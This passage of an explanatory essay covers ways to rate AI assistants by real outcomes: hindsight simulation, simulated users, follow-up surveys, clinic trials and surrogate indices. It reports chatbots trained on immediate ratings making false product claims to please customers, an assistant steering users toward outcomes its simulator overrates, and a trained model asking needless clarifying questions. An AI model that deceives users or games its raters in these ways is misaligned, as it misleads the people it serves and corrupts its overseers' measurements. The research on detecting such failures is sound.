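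The satisfaction benchmark limits this risk by building profiles from multiple-choice answers and storing payment details separately. Its researchers also scanned the conversations for phone numbers, bank cards and email addresses, but acknowledge that personal information may remain in the free text. This scan would miss personal details in ordinary sentences, such as "I haven't told my manager yet".

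Annotators rarely need the user's whole profile. For the resignation letter, they only need to know that the user "had not yet decided". If the user wrote that down at the start, nobody has to read their earlier conversations to find it. A written goal also lets the user choose what to reveal, whereas a memory can reveal something they mentioned months ago for a different purpose.

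## Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Added context can't show an annotator what happened after the conversation, and follow-up takes days or weeks. It is faster to have a language model predict what the user will do and how it will turn out, then show the rater that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

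The method addresses a weakness of immediate ratings. A customer who has just talked to a shopping chatbot rates it partly on how well they expect the purchase to go, and much of that expectation comes from the chatbot. If the chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who believes the claim will be pleased even if it is false. Training on such ratings can teach the chatbot to raise expectations instead of giving good advice.

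### From the conversation to the training update

In the main experiment, a customer chooses among three products of the same kind, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, with some features marked as not specified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. The method has five steps:

1. A language model plays the customer and talks to the chatbot.
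2. The simulated customer thinks over the conversation and buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts the consequences of a decision, works out whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The simulated customer learns the result and gives a hindsight rating. To produce training data, the customer deals with two shops and says which gave better service.
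5. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons. They either fit a reward model and use reinforcement learning, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on immediate ratings, which leave out the third step.

In one test conversation, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010 and had no specified resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B as the cheapest 8K television, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

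To check the results, the researchers gave each decision a *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,200 and the customer pays $1,500 for another suitable one, the score is 1,200 / 1,500 = 0.8. Oddly, a chatbot that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would average 0, the same as one whose good and bad advice cancelled out.

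### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, including the products' real features, and let z be the user's state of mind, including what they now believe. The user then acts, and gains or loses r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at each later step. Their utility over N further steps is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Let V(s, z) be the average utility of a user with state of mind z who acts in world s. The two values are then

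foresight value = E[V(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[V(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs P(s)

The user's state of mind affects both values, because a customer who believes the chatbot is more likely to buy what it recommends. In the foresight value, it also determines how well the purchase is expected to turn out. Suppose the chatbot's claim makes a customer 95% sure that television B has 8K resolution, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. If a world model that is not given the claim assigns a 10% chance to 8K resolution, the hindsight value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. A more convincing claim would raise the foresight value of buying it without changing the hindsight value.

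### What the theorem proves

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. Suppose a rater compares two futures, sees what happens in each for N steps, and prefers the first with probability σ(β × difference in utility), where β measures how consistently the rater picks the better one. If D is the difference over the whole future, the probability that the rater prefers the first lies between σ(β(D − e)) and σ(β(D + e)), where

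e = (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, e is 3.14 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40, while two futures can differ by at most 10. If D and β are both 1, a rater who saw everything would prefer the better future 73% of the time. The theorem allows anything from 11% to 98% after 10 steps, but only 70% to 76% after 40.

The limit shrinks quickly because γ = 0.9 gives very little weight to events after 40 steps. For someone who cares about their knee a year after a marathon, γ might be 0.99, and e would still be 66 out of a possible 100 after 40 steps.

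The theorem also assumes that the rater sees what really happens, so it bounds the error from stopping early but not the error from a wrong simulation. Simulating more steps reduces the first error but gives the world model more chances to be wrong. For example, if the simulated reward at each step can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction and γ = 0.9, these mistakes can add up to 1.37 to the error in a comparison after 10 steps and 1.97 after 40.

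### Results in training

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, trained with reinforcement learning. Both scores can range from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Average satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as the world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

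With immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement. Hindsight ratings made the average positive, but it was still far below the score of 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

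The table shows results for *partial* hindsight, in which the customer learned only about the product they had bought. The gap between satisfaction and utility was smaller when the customer also learned about the other products. The same pattern appeared with DPO, with the newer Llama-3-8B, and in versions of the experiment about restaurants and online courses. On TrustLLM, a set of tests unrelated to shopping, average accuracy on tasks that test for made-up answers was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

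*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also reports that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth of what they say. It uses the marketplace data along with other tests.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Each participant received a requirement and could ask about the feature, ask about the price or make a decision. They rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

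| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, and would have slightly preferred the worse one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, users' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with their true utility.

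This is good evidence that ratings given before the outcome can be badly misleading, and that people change their ratings when they learn the outcome. It is weaker evidence that simulated outcomes would work elsewhere, because the models are small and old, the participants spent no money of their own, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance.

The raters in training were also language models. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, gave the ratings and, in the main runs, acted as the world model. To compare its choices with people's, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Agreement in all ten scenarios is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and majority votes hide disagreement between individuals.

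The most important limitation is that the experimenters already had the relevant facts. They wrote the requirement and the product table, so predicting the outcome mostly meant checking one against the other. An outside annotator with the same table could have spotted the false claim about television B without any simulation, much as tool records can show that an assistant never changed a booking. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing an outcome from the benefit of knowing the facts, and no such table exists for a decision like whether to resign.

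### What a simulation can add to a log

Suppose a company uses simulated outcomes to label the log of the resignation letter. The world model is given the same log as the annotator, and the log doesn't show whether this user had decided to leave. The model can only simulate a possible user. If it simulates users in the right proportions, the user will have already decided to leave in 70% of the simulations.

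If the annotator bases the label on one imagined future, the label will be 1 or −1 at random, and its average squared error will be 1.68, twice the calibrated label's 0.84, because the imagined user varies as well as the real one. Averaging many imagined futures brings the error toward 0.84 but never below it. Simulation can help annotators think through what a resignation usually leads to. It can also supply facts about the world that they lack, but not facts about this particular user.

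In training, one simulated outcome per conversation may be enough, because the random variation averages out across conversations. But the world model, rather than the annotator, then has to correctly predict the mix of users and what happens to them.

### Whether an assistant can exploit the simulator's errors

Liang and colleagues argue that even if the world model makes mistakes, the assistant has no incentive to distort the model's predictions. The model does not need the conversation as input, so nothing the assistant says can change the model's prediction of how a given purchase turns out.

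This is right about persuasion, but the assistant can still influence which decision the user makes. Let a be the user's decision, U(a) its true value and Û(a) the value the simulator gives it. Training on the simulated value maximizes

E[Û(a)] = E[U(a)] + E[Û(a) − U(a)]

The last term is the average error over the decisions users make. An assistant can increase it by steering users toward decisions the simulator overrates, unless the error is the same for every decision.

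Suppose the simulator overestimates the job market and predicts that undecided users who resign will gain 0.5, when they actually lose 1. Writing the letter at once then scores an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, while asking first still scores 0.63. Training favours the immediate letter, although its true average benefit is only 0.40. The assistant has learned, without any deception, to make the decisions whose outcomes the simulator already predicted wrongly.

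With the weaker world model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which is somewhat reassuring. But errors in reading a product table may be scattered, favouring no particular product. A model that consistently predicted overly good outcomes for resignations, loans or medical treatments would be more dangerous, and the experiment did not test this.

An assistant can also earn a good rating because of what the simulation leaves out. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer choosing among three products wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, at $950 and $770 respectively. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The customer would then learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, despite having paid $180 too much. The true utility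 is 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the harm is small, but correcting the error would require showing the customer all three products, not more training on such ratings.

Finally, the rater still reads the conversation, so flattery can pay when the outcome is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Other methods simulate only the next few messages, which are easier to predict. Raters who see a single reply often undervalue clarifying questions, because a question looks less helpful than an answer until they see what it leads to. Showing them the simulated messages can correct this error.

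Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this on short factual questions that different people had answered differently. A question about football, for example, can have one answer for American football and another for soccer. For each accepted answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. If the assistant asked a clarifying question, each user replied and the assistant then gave a final answer. The label was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and a direct answer won ties so that the assistant would not ask needlessly. With one user for each meaning of football, a direct answer satisfies at most one of them, but a good clarifying question can lead to the right answer for both.

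The baseline was an ordinary reward model that ranked the questions without access to what followed. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the assistant's answers match the ones users wanted.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary reward model | Simulated later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
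| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

These assistants always asked a question. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with about 21 for versions that always answered directly. Zhang and colleagues used one model to simulate users in training and another, GPT-4, in testing, so the gains did not come from learning one simulator's habits. Still, the simulated users knew exactly what they meant, and each wanted an answer of a few words. Someone who is unsure about resigning might not be able to answer a clarifying question as clearly.

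Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. Their method scores a reply m by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, later turns | g)]

Here g is the user's goal, which is given to the simulator but not to the assistant. R combines success at the task with a language model's score for how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. The simulation runs for only a few turns to save computation, and two turns gave a good balance between computation and results.

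In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is code that also removes common words, which the user did not request. The other is a clarifying question about the user's preferences. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the reply preferred the code. When the simulation continued for two or three turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

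Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and had 201 people write documents with either the trained model or a version without this training. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, though one participant complained of having to repeat information. On a separate test, however, the trained model asked for clarification on about 28% of questions that were already clear, compared with about 10% for the original model.

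Neither method covers what happens after the conversation ends, so a rater can learn that a question led to a better letter, but not whether the user should have sent it. The rewards also measure success at a goal that the researchers gave the simulated user, so the goal is known, as it is in the shopping experiment but not in ordinary logs.

### Training against simulated users and testing with real ones

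All these methods depend on simulated users behaving enough like real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulators and then having people use the resulting assistants. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. The same judges provided the reward throughout.

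In the study, 283 people chose a writing task from a list and compared two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

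Tests with other simulators showed part of the problem in advance. The scores are the judges' ratings, from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator, used only in tests | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

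The assistant trained with role-playing gained 20 points with its own simulator and 12 with the others, but none with real people. A gain that carries over to unfamiliar simulators can therefore still fail to carry over to real people. The judges may be part of the reason, since an assistant can learn what a particular judge rates highly.

A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger WildChat simulator did. This suggests that data from real users matters more than general ability. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages and a range of personalities helped somewhat.

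CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and its assistant did well with real people. One difference is that its reward compared the finished document with a reference article, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on judges' opinions. A more objective measure of the result may make up for a less realistic simulated user.

### How simulated customers differ from people

Two studies from 2026 used people in place of the simulated customers in τ-Bench, the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark used in *GAUGE*. One of them, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), first changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate of the same agent, GPT-4o, ranged from 67% to 76% on retail tasks. A 9-point difference between two agents could therefore come entirely from the choice of simulator.

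They next had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty and so that the agent had succeeded with simulated customers half the time on average. The agent succeeded with US participants 45.2% of the time overall, but when compared level by level, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the levels were based on only five runs of each task. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

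Simulation was less accurate for some groups. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). An assistant trained only with simulated customers could get worse for that group without the training results showing it.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. An agent that learns from a simulator that rarely makes such mistakes has little opportunity to learn to prevent them.

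*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. These simulators tended to supply all the necessary details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

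Simulated ratings were also too favourable. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. Raising every assistant's ratings equally would not affect comparisons between them, but if a simulator did not give lower ratings for behaviour that annoys people, training on its ratings would not discourage that behaviour.

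The best kind of simulator may depend on the task. In this study, UserLM-8B, another model trained on WildChat users' messages, scored 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and one group of people compared with another scored about 93. Zhou and colleagues think the specialized models struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each task. Training on real messages may help with open-ended writing, as Suh and colleagues found, but not with a complicated booking.

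Asking a model to behave more like a person is not a simple solution either. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made some habits more realistic but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, simulators did better when given profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles. The simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings for both maths tutoring and document writing.

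*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses simulators that model both what users type and their unstated evaluation of the assistant. Assistants trained with them met more of the requirements in the WildBench test than assistants trained with other simulators. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) predicts from a person's history how they will engage with a recommended item, and uses the prediction as a reward. The paper describes its simulator as a useful proxy, not an oracle. Even a perfect prediction of engagement would not show whether the person was better off, so a company also has to choose carefully which outcome to simulate.

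Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That would test how well a simulator imitates a conversation, but not how well it predicts what happens afterward, which matters most for a hindsight rating. The people in these studies bought imaginary televisions, changed imaginary orders or wrote about topics from a list, so they had few real consequences to report. Checking whether a simulator correctly predicts what follows a resignation letter requires asking people who sent one.

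## Following up with users weeks later

Six weeks after asking an assistant to write a resignation letter, a user can say whether they sent it, how they have managed for money and whether they would do it again. The log contains none of this, and a simulated outcome is only a guess. But users forget, many never reply, and a decision to resign has several causes, so how far the answers can be trusted depends on how the follow-up is designed.

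### What to ask and when

A follow-up should ask what the user did, what resulted, and whether they would make the same choice again. Actions are the easiest to remember and sometimes the easiest to check. Results can be bad even when the advice was good, because luck also affects them. The last question lets users weigh gains and losses by their own standards, but people may defend a decision they can't reverse.

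Specific questions work better than general ones. "Have you given notice?" has a definite answer, whereas "Did you follow the advice?" requires users to remember the advice and tempts them to say yes. The questionnaire can also list one suggestion that the assistant never made. If 20% of users say they followed it, the other answers probably contain some false claims too.

The follow-up has to come after the outcome but before the user forgets the details. A fever usually passes within days, while finding a new job can take months. Asking too early can also give the wrong answer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, gives an example from Facebook. When the site began sending only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on it, but after a year they spent more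 than a comparison group. The experts considered such reversals rare overall but more common for changes to the quality of content, and better advice is arguably such a change.

One solution is to contact users twice, first with a short message after a week or two to ask what they did, and again later to ask how it turned out.

### What would have happened anyway

Most people who have decided to resign will do so whether or not an assistant writes their letter. To find out what the assistant changed, researchers need a comparison group, preferably chosen at random. People who never asked for a letter would be a poor comparison because fewer of them were thinking of leaving.

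Suppose a company randomly splits users who request a resignation letter into two equal groups. The first group gets an assistant that writes the letter at once, and the second gets one that first asks whether they are sure. As before, 30% of users are undecided, and the question leads them to put off resigning. Eight weeks later, everyone in the first group has resigned, compared with 70% of the second. The choice of assistant caused the 30-point difference, although nobody can tell from the first group's logs which users would have waited. With the benefits assumed earlier, about 150 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in average benefit, 0.63 against 0.40.

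The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A company choosing between two versions of its assistant can compare users of each, and no user has to go without help. To learn whether the assistant is useful at all, the company needs a group that uses something else, such as a search engine. In either case, both groups must answer questions about the same actions.

Random assignment also makes labelling easier, because annotators can record how things turned out without estimating how much of the outcome the conversation caused. What would have happened anyway is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average outcome from the other's.

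This works only for averages. To link an outcome to a single conversation, researchers can ask the user what else influenced them and whether they would have resigned anyway. The user can only guess, because they never saw what would have happened without the conversation. The programmers were making a similar guess when they misjudged how much time AI had saved them.

### A trial of personal advice

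*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed up people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions varied across these eight groups in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete advice, and included personal information about the participant. The ninth group, a control, discussed hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the follow-up,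 which paid £18 an hour, compared with at least £12 an hour for the first session.

An annotator reading the logs would probably have found little to object to in the chatbot's advice. A separate model screened every chatbot message and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. When the researchers read the flagged messages, they judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. These figures leave out any harmful advice that the filter missed.

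In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people reported following the advice. The figure was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information and 73.6% when it did not.

But well-being improved no more in the advice groups than in the control group. Straight after the conversation it was slightly lower than in the control group, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, and the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Without a control group, this would have looked like a benefit of the advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

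These results don't show that the advice was useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so neither can be compared with people who had no conversation. Better career advice might also take longer than three weeks to affect well-being. The trial tested one short conversation with a model from 2024, and people with more urgent problems might have responded differently.

In the control group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice. Some probably did, because the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies too. Others may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The trial relied on self-reports, so it can't separate these explanations. The 16-point gap between the groups also doesn't measure how much the advice changed behaviour, because the groups received different advice. Asking everyone whether they had applied for a job or seen a doctor would have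 been more informative.

Participants in the trial's advice groups also rated how severe their problem was, and a language model rated it from the conversation. The two ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.35. Some of the disagreement may come from people using the severity scale differently. Still, an annotator who relies on the log to identify the users with the most at stake will often pick the wrong ones. This matters because 62% of people who called their problem very severe still reported following the advice.

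### Better records and patients' health

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, compared experts' ratings of medical records with what happened to patients. Penda gave about half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their notes and decisions during a visit and warn them of possible errors. Like annotators of chatbot logs, the experts had to judge from a text whether an AI system had helped someone they never met.

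*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse the results. Penda randomly chose which clinicians received the AI tool, and 108 doctors rated a sample of records without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

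Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38.5% of patients in each group answered.

The tool changed the records as well as the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The improvement was also larger when language models rated the records than when doctors did, with a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors by GPT-4.1's ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them, so the clinicians may have learned to write what such a model rates highly.

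Patients' behaviour could also be misleading. Patients who received medication that doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). The researchers think patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that counted not seeking care elsewhere as a good outcome would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

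Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients much more thoroughly in a later trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They again assigned clinicians at random, and analysed 9,347 patients. Callers who did not know each patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and tried again daily if nobody answered. They lost contact with only about 1% of patients. Family doctors then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure, such as a missed diagnosis, unplanned emergency care or a return visit for the same symptoms.

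Experts again preferred the records written with the tool. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

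The experts may still have been right about the care, because most patients recover anyway and the trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest reduction. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Experts rating the records can detect an improvement in care much sooner, but their ratings can't show how much it matters to patients' health.

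### Who replies

When many users don't reply to a follow-up, those who do may not be representative. Suppose an assistant helped 600 of 1,000 users, and 40% of those it helped reply, compared with 20% of the rest. The company would receive 240 replies from users who were helped and 80 from users who weren't, so it would estimate that the assistant helped 75% of users, when it actually helped 60%.

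The other 680 users could have fared in any way. If none of them were helped, the true share is 24%, and if all were, it is 92%. In general, if a share r of users reply and a share p of the replies report help, then

lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two is 1 − r, the share who did not reply. Sending the same survey to ten times as many users would not narrow it.

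In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again an average of 12 months later. Only 439 (37.1%) took part again. The table compares this with the other studies.

| Study | Time until follow-up | Share followed up | Gap between lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
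| Agweyu and colleagues | 14 days | About 99% | 1 point |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | About 95% | 5 points |
| Korom and colleagues | 8 days | About 38.5% | 61 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 37.1% | 63 points |

The delay alone doesn't explain the differences in response rates, since the follow-up with the shortest delay has one of the lowest rates. The later Penda trial enrolled only patients who were willing and able to take calls, and its callers kept trying to reach them. This approach avoids losing people later, but the results may not apply to patients who didn't want to be called.

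Most of the missing Character.AI users were lost because they were no longer active on Prolific, the paid research website where the researchers had recruited them, not because they refused. After a year, 59.5% of the participants were inactive there. Of the remaining 478 or so, roughly 92% replied. The researchers might have kept many more people if they had had another way to contact them.

People who were single or had lower well-being at the start were also more likely to return, while heavier chatbot users were more likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning from their first answers and adjusts the results accordingly. They acknowledge that it can't remove bias from differences they didn't measure. Their main result was that people who continued to use the chatbots heavily tended to have lower well-being. The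 survey had no randomly assigned comparison group, so it can't establish whether the chatbots were the cause.

A company with logs from every user can make a similar adjustment. If users who asked for resignation letters rarely reply to the survey, the company can give more weight to those who do. This works if users with the same log are equally likely to reply whether or not the assistant helped them, but not if people who regret resigning avoid the survey.

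It is safer to pursue a random sample of the people who did not reply, with phone calls or higher pay. In the example, 360 of the 680 had been helped, or 53%. If the company reached 100 of them at random, it would expect about 53 to report help, and could combine the two groups:

0.32 × 75% + 0.68 × 53% = 60%

If 20 of those 100 still did not answer, the range of possible values would be about 14 points wide, down from 68.

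### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

Some outcomes take too long to wait for. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to predict the long-term effect of a change from its early effects. The method combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records which version each person received and some early signals, but ends before the late outcome. The other records early signals and late outcomes for people outside the experiment.

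Let Y be the late outcome, S the early signals and X what was known about the person beforehand. The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome among similar people with the same early signals:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers estimate this function from the second dataset and use it to predict an outcome for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

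Suppose past follow-ups show that, three months later, 80% of users who gave a thumbs-up would make the same decision again, compared with 40% of those who didn't. If a new version of the assistant raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up from 50% to 70%, the index predicts that the share who would make the same decision again will rise from 60% to 68%.

This prediction depends on three assumptions. The first is that the groups in the experiment differ at the start only by chance, which random assignment ensures. The second and most important here, *surrogacy*, is that once the early signals and the person's characteristics are known, also knowing which version the person used does not help predict the late outcome. The third, *comparability*, is that early signals predict late outcomes in the same way in both datasets.

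Surrogacy would fail if the new version got its extra thumbs-up by flattering users without helping them, because the share who would make the same decision again would stay at 60%. Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait also attracts people who have no interest in buying. They recommend combining several signals, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website.

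Surrogacy can also fail when something unrecorded affects both the early signals and the outcome. A user with plenty of free time may use a service more this week and also next year, so past data will exaggerate how much this week's use affects next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even if a change to the service affects the outcome only through the early signals.

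An assistant affects users mainly through the text it writes, so the whole log is a better surrogate than a thumbs-up. The calibrated label is in effect a surrogate index with the log as its early signal, and it fails in the same way when the assistant acts on information missing from the log.

The method has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California, using data from three places to predict the programme's long-term effects in a fourth. Estimates based on the first six quarters of employment data were close to the nine-year results, and their standard errors were 35% smaller.

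*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but high agreement is easier to achieve when many changes have no clear effect at either date. Among changes with a clear benefit after 63 days, the predictions identified at most 79%.

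These companies mostly want to predict whether customers will stay, and this week's use naturally helps predict next month's. There is no equally obvious early sign of whether someone will regret resigning. Sigerson and colleagues also describe a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, a music service, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

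### Correcting log labels with a small follow-up

Neither of the two datasets behind a surrogate index records both the version a person used and their late outcome, so researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with those datasets alone. A small follow-up of each version's users records both. In the thumbs-up example, it would show that about 69% of the new version's satisfied users would make the same decision again, instead of the expected 80%.

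The same follow-up can correct log labels. The company labels every conversation, contacts a random sample of the users, and calculates

corrected average = average label + average of (outcome − label) in the sample

If the labels average 0.70 and outcomes in the sample are on average 0.10 lower than their labels, the corrected figure is 0.60. This correction removes the annotators' average bias even if they all share the same mistaken belief. In the earlier example, annotators labeled the immediate resignation letter 0.8 because they thought 90% of users had already decided. If the follow-up could measure benefit accurately, following up with 200 of those users would give an average benefit of about 0.4 with a standard error of 0.065, which is precise enough to show that 0.8 was wrong.

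Correcting annotators' ratings separately for each type of request is more useful than applying one correction to the whole collection, because annotators may overrate resignation letters and underrate recipes. But it requires more replies, since even fifty for each of 40 types would mean 2,000.

Labels make the corrected average more precise only if they predict outcomes. Suppose 60% of outcomes are good, and the company has 100,000 labels and 500 follow-ups. The follow-ups alone would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Adding labels with a correlation of 0.55 with outcomes would reduce it to 1.8, but a correlation of 0.35 would reduce it only to 2.1. Another million labels would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 500 follow-ups.

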